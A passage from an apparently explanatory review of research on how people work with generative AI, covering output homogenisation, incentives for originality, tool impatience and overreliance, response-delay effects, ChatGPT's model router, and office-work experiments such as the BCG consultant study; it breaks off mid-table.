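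Another assumption is that a result closer to what the user wants takes more effort. Martin told Kellogg Insight that to work faster, "somewhere you're letting go of something for the sake of speed". But in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) found that people who gave up control reported taking about as long as those who kept it. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI and, on another day, one with ChatGPT 3.5. For the second story, some students could only accept or reject what the AI produced at each stage, some came up with the idea and outline themselves, and others worked with the AI throughout. Compared with the first story, the change in overall quality was 0.43 points lower on a 7-point scale for students who could only accept or reject than for those who worked with the AI throughout (p = 0.007). The stories from the accept-or-reject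 group were also more alike.

The students followed assigned methods, so the experiment shows little about how much effort people would choose to put in. The AI it used is also several generations old. Still, the results suggest that supplying an idea at the start may take less time than λ implies, perhaps because it reduces the need for corrections later.

The AI could also help users explain what they want. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) considers an AI that asks about a few preferences and infers the rest, and it also attributes the sameness of outputs to preferences that users leave unstated. Martin suggested to Kellogg Insight that the AI could offer two contrasting versions. Choosing between two speeches takes less effort than describing one, so either change would in effect lower λ.

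### Paying people to be original

Much of the earlier evidence that AI makes work more alike came from people with no particular reason to stand out. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories, some with the option of story ideas from GPT-4. The writers earned nothing extra for writing well. Readers rated stories by writers who could use the AI ideas as more novel and closer to publishable, but those stories were more similar to one another.

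Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, object that people in such experiments may take the first suggestion just to finish quickly. They ran two randomised experiments with online workers. In one, 200 people had up to 20 minutes to write a story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people had up to nine minutes to write a product pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera.

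Half of the participants in each experiment could use a chat model, GPT-5 mini, and had to send it at least one request. Independently of that, half were told that only the most original entries would earn a bonus, and the other half were told that anyone who met the standard for technical quality on a grading guide would earn one. A perfect score on the pitch was worth $2, on top of $4 for taking part.

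Jo and Raghavan measured similarity with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can calculate how close two texts are. They compared each text with all the others from the same group. The figures below, from one of their seven embedding models, show how much more similar to one another the AI-assisted texts were than texts written without AI for the same kind of bonus. Identical texts score 1 on this scale.

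| | Stories | Pitches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First AI drafts, bonus for quality | 0.196 | 0.173 |
| Final texts, bonus for quality | 0.062 | 0.117 |
| First AI drafts, bonus for originality | 0.221 | 0.157 |
| Final texts, bonus for originality | 0.043 | 0.030 |

The first drafts closely resembled one another, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up in". People then rewrote much of the text. Even with no reward for being different, they removed about two thirds of the extra similarity from the stories, but only about a third from the pitches, where the short format and fixed product details left less room for changes. Final texts written with AI were still more alike than those written without it, and the difference was statistically significant in 19 of 28 comparisons across both experiments, both bonuses and all seven embedding models.

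For the pitches, the originality bonus cut the remaining effect of AI from 0.117 to 0.030, a reduction of about 74% (confidence interval ±35 percentage points). Three other general-purpose embedding models gave reductions between 66% and 79%. The two models designed to pick up writing style gave reductions of only 8% and 28%, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. This is partly because the bonus also led people without AI to write in more varied styles, so the gap between the groups hardly closed.

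For the stories, the same calculation gives a reduction of 30%, plus or minus 85 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a 100% reduction. Jo and Raghavan attribute the wide interval to the smaller sample.

Incentives undid much of the homogenisation in the content of a short pitch, but not clearly in its style or in stories. That broadly fits the model. Rewarding people for a more distinctive result makes each unit of effort worth more, which is like lowering λ. Sameness shrinks as λ falls but disappears only when explaining takes no effort. Larger rewards might do more than a dollar or two did.

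However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of paying for originality. The originality group also competed for a limited number of bonuses, and its story writers imagined entering a contest with thousands of entries, while the other story writers imagined a class assignment. Any of these differences could have made people try harder to stand out. A bonus for originality also rewards people for differing from others, whether or not the result suits their own taste. If a writer who wanted a conventional story wrote a strange one to win the bonus, the group's stories would be more diverse, but that story would be further from what the writer wanted.

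The gain in variety came with a modest fall in technical quality. Jo and Raghavan had a chat model, GPT-6 Luna, grade the texts using the guide the quality group had seen, and its total scores correlated at 0.87 with those of a person who graded 40 of the stories. People paid for originality scored somewhat lower than those paid for quality, and people with AI scored higher than those without it under either bonus. Weaker writing doesn't explain the variety, because among pitches with the same quality score, those written with AI for the originality bonus were still less alike. The grader was told to ignore creativity, so the scores can't show whether readers would have preferred the more unusual texts.

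AI saved the story writers only about 10% of their time. Those who had it took 18.6 minutes on average, and those without it took 20.6. The time limit may hide part of the difference. The average without AI is above 20 minutes, so some of those writers must have used the five extra minutes given to people whose story missed the required length. Jo and Raghavan also point out that the bonuses gave people a reason to keep working, and that reading and revising AI text takes time. Writers with AI could have accepted a first draft and left after five minutes, but on average they stayed much longer.

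Most of the recovered variety seems to have come from people's own editing. In the typical pitch, 67% of the wording came from the AI when writers were paid for originality, compared with 87% when they were paid for quality, although the two groups put similar effort into prompting. Story writers paid for originality spent up to 50% longer on their prompts, with no matching gain in variety. The model treats prompts and edits as a single message, but here people seem to have conveyed their taste better by editing than by prompting.

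People with more experience of AI also kept more of its text. If experience made explaining easier, the model would predict that they would keep less. Experienced users may trust the AI more, or may have had a different goal, such as finishing with less effort.

An incentive to be original only helps if people can tell what is common. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied websites that 73 graduate students built for 73 different businesses, mostly with Lovable, a tool that turns written requests into finished sites. The students' grade rewarded original design that avoided a generic AI look, but many of the sites still closely resembled another. The typical site scored 49 for similarity to its closest match, compared with an average of 23 across all pairs. The most similar pair, two unrelated IT consultancies, scored 86.

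The study has no comparison group that worked without AI, and the students shared an instructor, a grading guide and a type of website, so the tool may not be the main cause of the sites' similarity. Nine builders recorded themselves thinking aloud as they worked, and only 3.4% of the 440 judgements they voiced about their sites concerned originality. They also mentioned wishes that they never put in a prompt, which left those choices to the tool's defaults. In a survey of 58 builders, neither satisfaction nor a sense of control was related to how unusual a site was. Each student could see that their own site looked finished, but not how much it looked like the other 72.

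## How users judge an answer, and what they give up for speed

In Castro and colleagues' model, users know what the AI will give them and what more effort would add, but real users have to guess both, usually before they see the answer. To test how well people choose when they do have the facts, Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *To Use or Not to Use*, told 508 people how long an automatic tool would take and how often it would make mistakes, then asked when they would use it.

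### Waiting for a tool or working by hand

Participants worked on a computer paint-by-numbers puzzle with 225 cells and four colours. They could colour every cell themselves or use Assisted Fill, which coloured the whole grid after a set delay and got some cells wrong. Qiao and colleagues, at the software company Autodesk, simulated the AI tool so that they could control its speed and accuracy exactly. They used 15 delays, from 0 to 210 seconds, and 16 error rates, from 0% to 75%. At 75%, the tool did no better than random colouring.

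Each participant completed one grid by hand and one with the tool, at a single combination of delay and error rate. Qiao and colleagues then asked each participant how long they would wait for a tool with that error rate, and what error rate they would accept after that delay. The answer about waiting decided whether the participant did a third grid by hand or with the tool. The researchers told participants to finish as fast as possible, and since everyone earned about $5, working slowly lowered their hourly wage.

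The tool saves time if the wait plus the repairs take less time than working by hand. One participant needed 180 seconds by hand. With a tool that got 35% of the cells wrong, the same person waited 150 seconds and spent 50 on repairs. At that error rate, the tool would have broken even with a wait of 130 seconds (180 − 50), but the participant was willing to wait only 45 seconds.

| Wait (seconds) | Wait plus repairs | Time saved against 180 by hand | Participant's choice |
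| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 65 | 115 | Use the tool |
| 45 | 95 | 85 | Use the tool |
| 60 | 110 | 70 | Work by hand |
| 90 | 140 | 40 | Work by hand |
| 120 | 170 | 10 | Work by hand |
| 150 | 200 | −20 | Work by hand |

The delay for the third grid was 60 seconds, which was over the participant's limit, so the participant worked by hand. Going by the earlier grids, this lost about 70 seconds.

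Qiao and colleagues call this mistake impatience, which means turning down a tool that would have saved time. They define overreliance as using a tool that takes more time than it saves. A person might fill the grid by hand in 150 seconds but fix only one cell a second, because hunting for errors breaks the rhythm. An instant tool that gets 75% of the cells wrong leaves 169 to fix, which takes this person 19 seconds longer than filling the grid by hand. A perfect tool that takes 195 seconds is 45 seconds slower.

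Participants chose well when the tool was both fast and accurate, or both slow and inaccurate. Impatience was most common with tools of middling speed and accuracy. In the answers about waiting, it appeared at error rates of 5% to 15% and delays of about 25 to 100 seconds. Participants over-relied on fast tools that got at least half the cells wrong and, in the answers about errors, on nearly perfect tools that took two minutes or longer.

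Two thirds of the participants said they had estimated how long each method would take. About 39% mentioned a gut feeling, such as a 30-second limit based on the length of a YouTube advertisement, and some gave both reasons. Neither approach brought people much closer to the best choice. A fixed 30-second limit, for example, can lead someone to refuse a good tool that takes 60 seconds and accept a bad one that takes 15.

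However, the pattern of mistakes is less informative than it looks because the answer scales had limits. If a tool makes so many errors that it isn't worth using even without a delay, the best answer to the waiting question is zero, and every wrong answer counts as overreliance. If a tool is so fast that it is worth using at any error rate, the best answer to the error question is 75%, and every wrong answer counts as impatience. Random answers would therefore have produced both mistakes in roughly the places Qiao and colleagues found them. The results show that people misjudged the tools, but they are weaker evidence that people lean towards impatience with one kind of tool and overreliance on another.

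To calculate the best answers to the error question, Qiao and colleagues also made the simplifying assumption that repair time rises in proportion to the number of errors. The participant above fixed 79 cells in 50 seconds, or about 1.6 a second. A 150-second delay left 30 seconds for repairs, enough to fix 47 cells, so the highest acceptable error rate was 21%. The participant had answered 10%, which Qiao and colleagues counted as impatience.

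But people also have to find the errors, and Qiao and colleagues deliberately made wrong cells hard to spot. Searching takes about as long however many cells are wrong. If it took 20 of the 50 seconds, the participant fixed cells at 2.6 a second. At the highest acceptable error rate, only 10 seconds would then remain for fixing, enough for 26 cells, which puts that rate at 12%. On that assumption, 10% was almost exactly right. Search time can also make people look too trusting if their tool made few errors, because they spent most of their repair time searching.

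Some of the remaining mistakes may reflect preferences for something other than speed, as over a quarter of the participants mentioned fun or effort. Some found colouring by hand relaxing, while one preferred the tool because "half full is easier than starting from scratch". Waiting three minutes for the tool takes longer than colouring by hand for two and a half, but it is less work. The software developers in Becker's study also misjudged how much time AI saved them, in tasks far closer to their real jobs.

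Participants had to fix every wrong cell before they could finish, so the experiment measures how people misjudge time but can't show whether they would accept worse work to save time. Outside the laboratory, people can leave the errors in. With the 150-second delay, the participant in the example loses 20 seconds by using the tool and fixing every error, but saves 30 seconds by fixing none. Being able to skip repairs makes a slow or inaccurate tool look much more attractive to anyone who does not have to deal with the errors later.

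### Why slower answers got higher ratings

In the puzzle, participants knew the error rate in advance and could compare each cell with its number. A person who asks a chat model for advice has no known error rate and no number to check against, and may look for other signs of quality, such as how long the answer takes. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month.

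Each participant did three writing tasks with help from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. Some created things, such as a slogan for a teachers' collaboration platform, and others gave advice, for example to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. Participants were randomly assigned to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every reply, and the rest followed at the same speed for everyone. During the wait, the screen showed only a pulsing cursor.

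Afterwards, participants rated the replies from 1 to 7 on seven questions. The delay made a statistically significant difference to two of the ratings.

| Delay | Thoughtfulness | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 6.19 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 6.44 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | No significant difference from the other delays |

The gains from 2 to 9 seconds are each about 0.3 SD. They are modest, partly because nearly everyone gave high ratings, which left little room for improvement. The evidence for usefulness is also fragile, because its p-value of 0.028 would not pass a strict correction for multiple tests. With seven ratings, that correction would require a p-value below about 0.007, and thoughtfulness is right at that threshold.

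Another weakness is that Tan and colleagues dropped 63 people whose typical delay was more than 20% longer than intended. That rule allowed only 0.4 extra seconds in the 2-second group but 4 in the 20-second group, so it may have removed more people with slow connections from the fast group. The three groups ended up almost equal in size, and there is no evidence that a slow connection makes people rate more generously, but the exclusion weakens the protection that random assignment gives against differences between the groups.

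Among the 140 people who noticed a delay, the most common response was that it made little or no difference (45%), while 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Complaints were more common after 20 seconds, when a few people wondered whether their internet connection had failed. Others put more information into each prompt so they would wait less often.

Still, the delay did not change how many prompts people sent or how often they copied text, and their trust in the answers stayed about the same. *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, a summary from NYU Tandon, the engineering school where Tan works, raises the concern that people may trust slow systems too much. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment's trust ratings do not support it. The summary also says that people found answers more useful after longer delays, but the paper shows a reliable gain only at 9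 seconds.

The ratings are a poor guide to output quality because the same model wrote all the replies and nobody graded the participants' finished work. A company could therefore raise its product's ratings by adding a pause, without improving the answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might slow some replies, but warn that a staged pause can mislead people about how much reasoning went into an answer. They recommend telling users about the pause or letting them control it.

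In live conversation, a pause has the opposite effect. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) studied people talking freely with virtual characters that run on a language model. The study found that longer delays made the characters seem less competent and engaging, and made people less willing to talk to them again. Participants hadn't been told that response speeds would differ. People may take a pause as a sign of care when they are waiting for a page of written advice, but as awkwardness or incompetence when they are in a conversation.

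### How people check what they get

Many people use chat models for news even though they expect mistakes. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes two interview studies, one by Northwestern University researchers with 20 people and one by the Center for News, Technology, and Innovation with 53. All 20 people in the Northwestern study preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher. Nick Hagar, one of the Northwestern researchers, said that users "know the answers they are getting are not perfect" but find the convenience worth it for most purposes.

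The Northwestern participants used chatbots for a quick overview and turned to established outlets for deeper research or important stories. People in the other study also saw chatbots as a supplement to journalism. This approach makes sense if people can tell in advance which stories are important and notice when the overview is wrong.

Participants in the Northwestern study often checked answers superficially. They looked for familiar names such as CNN or the New York Times among the citations, often without opening the links. Some reasoned that because they trusted CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it. But a chatbot can cite a trusted outlet incorrectly. Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found misattributed quotes and invented links when it tested chatbots. Users would catch these errors by opening the links, but not by looking only at the outlet's name.

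Missing information is harder to notice. CJR reports that Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, who also worked on *Reactive Writers*, found that Google's AI summaries were shorter and less specific for places with little local news. The facts in such a summary may be correct, but readers can't see what it leaves out. Thin sources make the summary superficial, and a reader in a hurry can easily mistake a short answer for a complete one.

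These studies rely on small groups describing their own habits, and people who prefer chatbots may overstate how carefully they use them. The studies show that some people knowingly accept imperfect answers, but not how common this is or how many errors those people miss.

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chat model Claude, used an automatic classifier to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The differences between those conversations and the rest are in percentage points.

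| What the user did | Change when Claude made an artifact |
| --- | --- |
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 |

With samples of this size, a difference of 3.1 points is at least twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. People who wanted a finished product described it in more detail but questioned the result less often. In Castro and colleagues' model, they put more effort into the message. The figures in a document may still be wrong even when the message is careful, so people still have to check them.

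Anthropic suggests that people may question polished work less because it looks finished. It also gives two other explanations that fit the data equally well. People may request artifacts for tasks in which facts matter less, such as designing a web page, or they may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing a colleague the draft. The classifier would record a user asking Claude to explain its reasoning but not a user testing a program and finding that it works, even though the test is a more thorough check.

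The sample also leaves out hurried users who took the first answer and left, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. People built on earlier replies to refine their work in 85.7% of the sampled conversations, but the figure for all use of Claude must be lower.

Those conversations were also 5.6 times as likely to include a question about Claude's reasoning. Anthropic therefore advises people to treat the first response as a starting point. The comparison does little to support this advice, though the advice may be good. A longer conversation gives people more chances to ask such a question, and someone who is unhappy with an answer will both question it and ask for changes. An experiment would have to give some users a polished document and others the same content in plain text, then count the planted errors each group found.

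### Quick answers or longer reasoning

Since 2025, many users of chat models have been able to trade time for quality more directly. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, which can take from seconds to minutes. Unlike the pauses in Tan's experiment, the extra time goes into computation that can improve the answer. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that reasons for longer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, expert reviewers preferred its answers to o3's in every category the company tested.

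Few people chose the slower reasoning models by hand. OpenAI's August 2025 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, describes a router that picks a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. In *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the technology site The Decoder quotes figures on the router's effect from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

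A preference for speed cannot explain all of the low use of reasoning models before the router, because many users did not know that different models existed. The jump in use afterwards shows how much the default matters, as it did for people who accepted the AI's default speech in Castro and colleagues' model.

Four months later, OpenAI withdrew the router for its largest group of users. In a notice of 11 December 2025, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, the company said that free users and subscribers to the $5 Go plan would get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, by default. They could still select the reasoning model from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

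The Decoder, citing WIRED's reporting, gives two motives. An unnamed source said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more to run. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

All three accounts may be true, and none comes with published data. A fall in daily use would be good evidence that people dislike waiting, because it reflects behavior rather than stated opinion, but the anonymous source gave no figure. The company's statement is hard to separate from its interest in lower costs, which is Gizmodo's explanation for the change. Paying users kept the router, which fits the cost motive, although they may also ask harder questions and care more about the answers.

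OpenAI's later changes to its paid reasoning mode give somewhat better evidence. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the thinking time in two settings, Standard and Light, because "we observed users prefer faster responses". On 3 February, it shortened Standard's thinking time slightly further. The company says it runs continuing experiments to balance quality and speed, but it does not describe them. Costs may have played a part too, though OpenAI has a reason not to make answers noticeably worse for paying customers.

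The January change also shortened the Extended setting by accident, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. For more than three weeks, the model spent less time thinking for people who had chosen that setting. They could not easily have noticed, because an answer does not show how much better it would have been with more time.

The company has since given users more ways to choose. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*, in April 2026 it put the controls for thinking effort into the menu where paying users pick a model. That month it also introduced Fast answers, an optional feature that replies quickly to common factual questions without using the person's past chats or saved memory. The trade of personalization for speed is unusually explicit here, but users lose little when everyone needs the same answer, as with a question about the Seven Wonders of the World.

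In August 2026, paying users also got a slider for how much effort ChatGPT puts into a reply. In *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, The Decoder doubts that the slider will help, because users had largely ignored the earlier menu of models.

### Why people rate slow answers higher but choose fast ones

Tan's participants preferred the slower replies, while ChatGPT's users seem to prefer the faster ones. These findings are compatible because people rating an answer have already waited for it and only have to say how good it seems, while people choosing between a fast and a slow mode must also decide whether a better answer is worth the wait. A question about thoughtfulness doesn't measure that.

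Each person in Tan's experiment experienced only one delay, so those who waited 20 seconds had no faster version to compare it with. Speed matters more when people can compare. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research on web search in which people tended to click on the page that loaded faster, even if the content was identical.

People in the 20-second group sent five or six prompts, so they waited about two minutes in total during a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. A reasoning model can take two minutes to answer a single question. Usefulness ratings were no higher after 20-second waits than after 9-second waits, which suggests that the benefit of a pause stops increasing quickly.

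Choosing the fast mode can be reasonable. The table below uses invented figures in which a quick answer takes 5 seconds and a reasoned one takes 60. Dividing the extra 55 seconds by the reduction in the chance of an error, as in Lijo's break-even calculation, gives the amount of time an error must waste before the longer wait is worthwhile.

| Question | Quick answer correct | Reasoned answer correct | Waiting pays if an error costs more than |
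| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple fact | 99% | 99.5% | About 3 hours |
| Ordinary work question | 90% | 95% | About 18 minutes |
| Hard problem | 50% | 80% | About 3 minutes |

For most simple facts, an error is far less harmful than losing three hours, so the quick answer is the better choice even though the reasoned one is more accurate. For a hard problem, almost any real use justifies the wait. Any single default will therefore be wrong for some questions, so sorting them by difficulty, as the router was meant to do, makes sense in principle.

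The calculation assumes that people do nothing while they wait. Qiao and colleagues recommend tools that run in the background, because the wait matters little if the user can work on something else. Five people in Tan's experiment, all in the 9-second group, said they had used the pause to plan their next prompt or reread the instructions. A wait of several minutes leaves time for another task, although switching back and forth takes time and effort.

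It also assumes that users know which row of the table they are in, which they rarely do. They can be sure of the wait but not of the gain in accuracy. Participants in the paint-by-numbers experiment misjudged the tool even though they knew its exact delay and error rate. ChatGPT users know neither, and a quick answer that reads well gives them little reason to ask again with more thinking time. People who find out that an answer was wrong may learn to wait next time, but those who only glance at the citations seldom find out.

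Some paint-by-numbers participants were too willing to wait for a slow and accurate tool. This may be compatible with the story of the router, because the alternatives to waiting were different. A participant who refused to wait had to colour 225 cells by hand, while a ChatGPT user who refuses to wait gets a finished answer at once, with faults that may be hard to see. People may accept a long wait to avoid work and still refuse a shorter one that would only make the answer more reliable.

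## Office tasks: faster in every case, better only in some

Unlike the people who coloured grids for Qiao and colleagues, office workers can submit a report that contains errors, so a study of office work has to measure quality as well as time. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that measured both, with 128 knowledge workers at one industrial company. Their three tasks were to find information (acquiring knowledge), put existing material into a usable form such as a summary (packaging knowledge), and produce something new, such as ideas for a product (creating knowledge).

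People who used AI finished all three tasks faster than those who didn't. Their work was better when packaging and creating knowledge, but worse when acquiring it.

### Why finding information went worse

*GenAI in knowledge work*, from the University of Ulm, and *The Value of GenAI in Knowledge Work*, a page from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, probably describe the same experiment, a joint project with the digital subsidiary of Liebherr, which makes cranes and construction machinery. Employees researched information, summarised content and developed ideas, some with a generative AI application and some without. The effect on quality depended on the task. Employees with weaker baseline performance gained most from the AI, and people who used it produced work that was more alike.

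One plausible reason for the split is that some results are easier to check than others. An employee can check a summary against the original text. When the AI is asked to find information, the employee has no such text, and would have to do much of the search themselves to discover that the answer is wrong or incomplete. Factual errors do less damage when the task is to come up with new ideas, because there is no single right answer.

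Checking the AI's answers would then take the most work in acquisition, where skipping the checks also saves the most time. An experiment could test this explanation by giving some employees the AI's sources along with its answers.

Sample size limits what the results can show. In a simple comparison of 64 people with AI and 64 without, researchers have only an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and they are more likely to miss smaller ones. Companies can therefore be more confident in the direction of each effect than in its size.

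*Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity*, by Edelman, Ngwe and Peng, reports two randomised trials with 310 people, who looked for information in files, emails and a calendar, caught up on a missed meeting, and wrote marketing text. People with the AI tool were faster, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy and quality, so the speed did not come only from careless answers. The result does not show that accuracy itself held up. The search task was also narrower than most research at work, because the material was already in the files and participants answered multiple-choice questions about it.

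### Consultants designing a shoe

The best-known experiment on office work divided tasks by whether the AI could do them. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) recruited 758 management consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They call the limit of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because AI may be able to do one task but not another that seems equally hard to a person.

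The researchers gave 385 consultants a product to develop and the other 373 a business case to solve. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to write prompts. They used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. The firm counted good work towards the consultants' annual bonuses but did not reward speed.

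In the product task, consultants developed a shoe for a neglected market by answering up to 18 questions. They listed ideas, divided the market into segments, drafted a press release and wrote a memo to inspire employees. Three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
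| Average grade | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| SD of grades | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Averaged over the two AI groups, consultants answered 12.2% more questions (about 16.6 instead of 14.8) and reached the last one 25.1% sooner. Unlike the illustrators, they could not turn faster work into free time, because they could not leave early and the last question, which asked for an outline of a 2,500-word article, was long enough to fill whatever time remained. This removed one reason to stop at a mediocre answer.

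Accounts of the experiment differ on how much quality rose. BCG's own report gives 40%, and *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) cites a figure above 40%. The published paper gives 32%, as does a later summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

Such percentages also depend on the grading scale. The average gain was about 1.4 points on a scale that starts at 1. If the graders had scored the same answers from 0 to 9, every grade would have been one point lower and the gain would have been 41%. When GPT-4 graded the answers, the gain in points was similar, but it was only 17% to 19% because GPT-4 gave the consultants without AI an average of 7.1.

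A comparison of ranks avoids this problem. Based on the test statistics Dell'Acqua and colleagues report, a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 earned a higher average grade than a randomly chosen one without it about 93% of the time. For consultants who had GPT-4 and the training, the figure was 98%. So the improvement was large, whichever percentage is right.

### Did AI make consultants more equal?

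The experiment is also well known for narrowing the gap between strong and weak consultants. Those who scored in the bottom half on the first task, which they did without AI, got grades about 43% higher on the second task, which they did with AI. The top half's grades rose by about 17%.

That comparison exaggerates the narrowing. Scores vary by chance from one task to the next, as the illustrators' did, so without any help some of the bottom half would probably have moved up and some of the top half down. Chance seems to have mattered a lot, since a consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second. Even if GPT-4 had helped everyone equally, the bottom half would have seemed to gain more.

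Grades varied more among BCG consultants with GPT-4 than among those without it, although BCG wrote that its consultants "converged" on a higher level. Any convergence among the Liebherr employees is also uncertain if the researchers ranked them by a single earlier task.

Better evidence that AI narrows gaps between people comes from *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, because education does not change from one task to the next. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina received an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to identify a business problem, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. About half had help from GPT-4.1, which raised scores by 1.24 SD among people with less education and 0.83 SD among those with more. The gap between the groups fell from 0.55 SD to 0.14 SD.

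### The business case that GPT-4 got wrong

The 373 consultants with the business case had to tell a company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply pasted in the instructions, the data and the interviews.

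| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% were right, and the share was on average 19 percentage points lower among those with AI. The paper's abstract has "19% less likely", but the relative fall is about 23%.

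This time consultants could move on when they had finished, and those with AI finished sooner. Consultants who used GPT-4 without training saved 6.8 minutes but made 13.9 more wrong recommendations per hundred. Lijo calculates that this saved time overall only if each wrong recommendation wasted less than 49 minutes (6.8 ÷ 0.139), or 47 minutes for consultants with training. Advising a company to invest in the wrong brand does far more harm than losing that much time.

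The consultants with training did worst, although the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The training may have made them more confident in the tool or taught them to hand over more of the work.

Most consultants evidently did not just accept the AI's answer. If GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, and everyone who ignored it did as well as the consultants without AI, then about 16% of the consultants with GPT-4 alone followed its recommendation, as did about 29% of those with training. If GPT-4 was sometimes right, more could have followed it. Either way, a minority who rely on the AI too much can seriously lower a firm's average.

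The 19 points come from a single case, the brand case, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it. They also tested the shoe questions in advance to confirm that GPT-4 could answer them well from simple prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants in their normal work, or how much of that work resembles either task.

GPT-4 is also long outdated, so the figures for speed, quality and errors reflect what AI could do in 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out, and a current model might well identify what the interviews implied. Two findings depend less on the model. The consultants could not tell from the case that the AI would fail at it, though the work was familiar and their bonuses were at stake, and the wrong recommendations were well written.

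### Whether graders reward polish over depth

Graders who did not know the correct brand rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was. AI improved these ratings whether or not the recommendation was right. Without AI, correct recommendations averaged 5.95 out of 10 and incorrect ones 5.33. After adjustment for differences between the groups, incorrect recommendations written with AI averaged roughly 6.8 to 7.1. A client choosing the more convincing report would often have picked a wrong answer written with AI over a right one written without it.

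Only about 20 consultants without AI gave a wrong answer, so the figure of 5.33 is imprecise. The consultants who went wrong with AI also probably include some good writers who would have found the right brand alone. The result shows that AI can improve the presentation without improving the analysis, so readers who take a coherent argument as a sign of careful analysis will make more mistakes. It doesn't show that graders mistake polished writing for good analysis, because the researchers asked them to judge the argument and not the answer.

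The shoe task has no correct answer to check the grades against, but the researchers had the work graded again. Students of product and industrial design with footwear experience rated each shoe idea separately for creativity, ignoring spelling and grammar. Ideas from consultants with AI scored 12% to 14% higher, less than half the gain in the main grades. Some of the longer answers' advantage may have come from how the AI organised and phrased them.

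But the single ideas came from only one of the 18 questions, and creativity is not the same as overall quality. When three of the design students graded complete answers to all 18 questions, the gain was 36% to 39%, larger than in the business students' grades. Adjusting for spelling and grammar errors did not change the results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this agreement as strong evidence that AI text does not systematically fool graders.

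It is good evidence that the business students were not easily impressed, but weaker evidence against a preference for polish that both kinds of grader share. Spelling is also the least important part of polish here, since the consultants could all spell. To separate polish from substance, researchers would have to rewrite the unaided answers in the AI's style, without adding content, and have both versions graded.

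### Short writing tasks and passive pasting

The first large experiment with ChatGPT, Noy and Zhang's *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), found no trade-off between speed and quality. About 450 college-educated professionals did short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, brief reports and emails. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and earned grades 18% higher, and the weaker writers gained most. Two weeks later, the participants given ChatGPT were twice as likely as the others to use it in their real jobs. The model is now several generations old, and the texts were short and needed little knowledge of a particular firm.

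Most of the ChatGPT users handed in its text with little or no editing, spending about three minutes on edits. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call submitting unchanged AI output "passive pasting". They warn that when weaker workers gain most in simple tasks, it may be because the AI did the job, not because the workers learned to do it better.

Pasting AI output unchanged has a predictable effect on average grades. Suppose five workers each write a report, and the AI's draft would earn a 7, so anyone who pastes it gets a 7.

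| Worker | By hand | Everyone pastes | The two best revise the draft |
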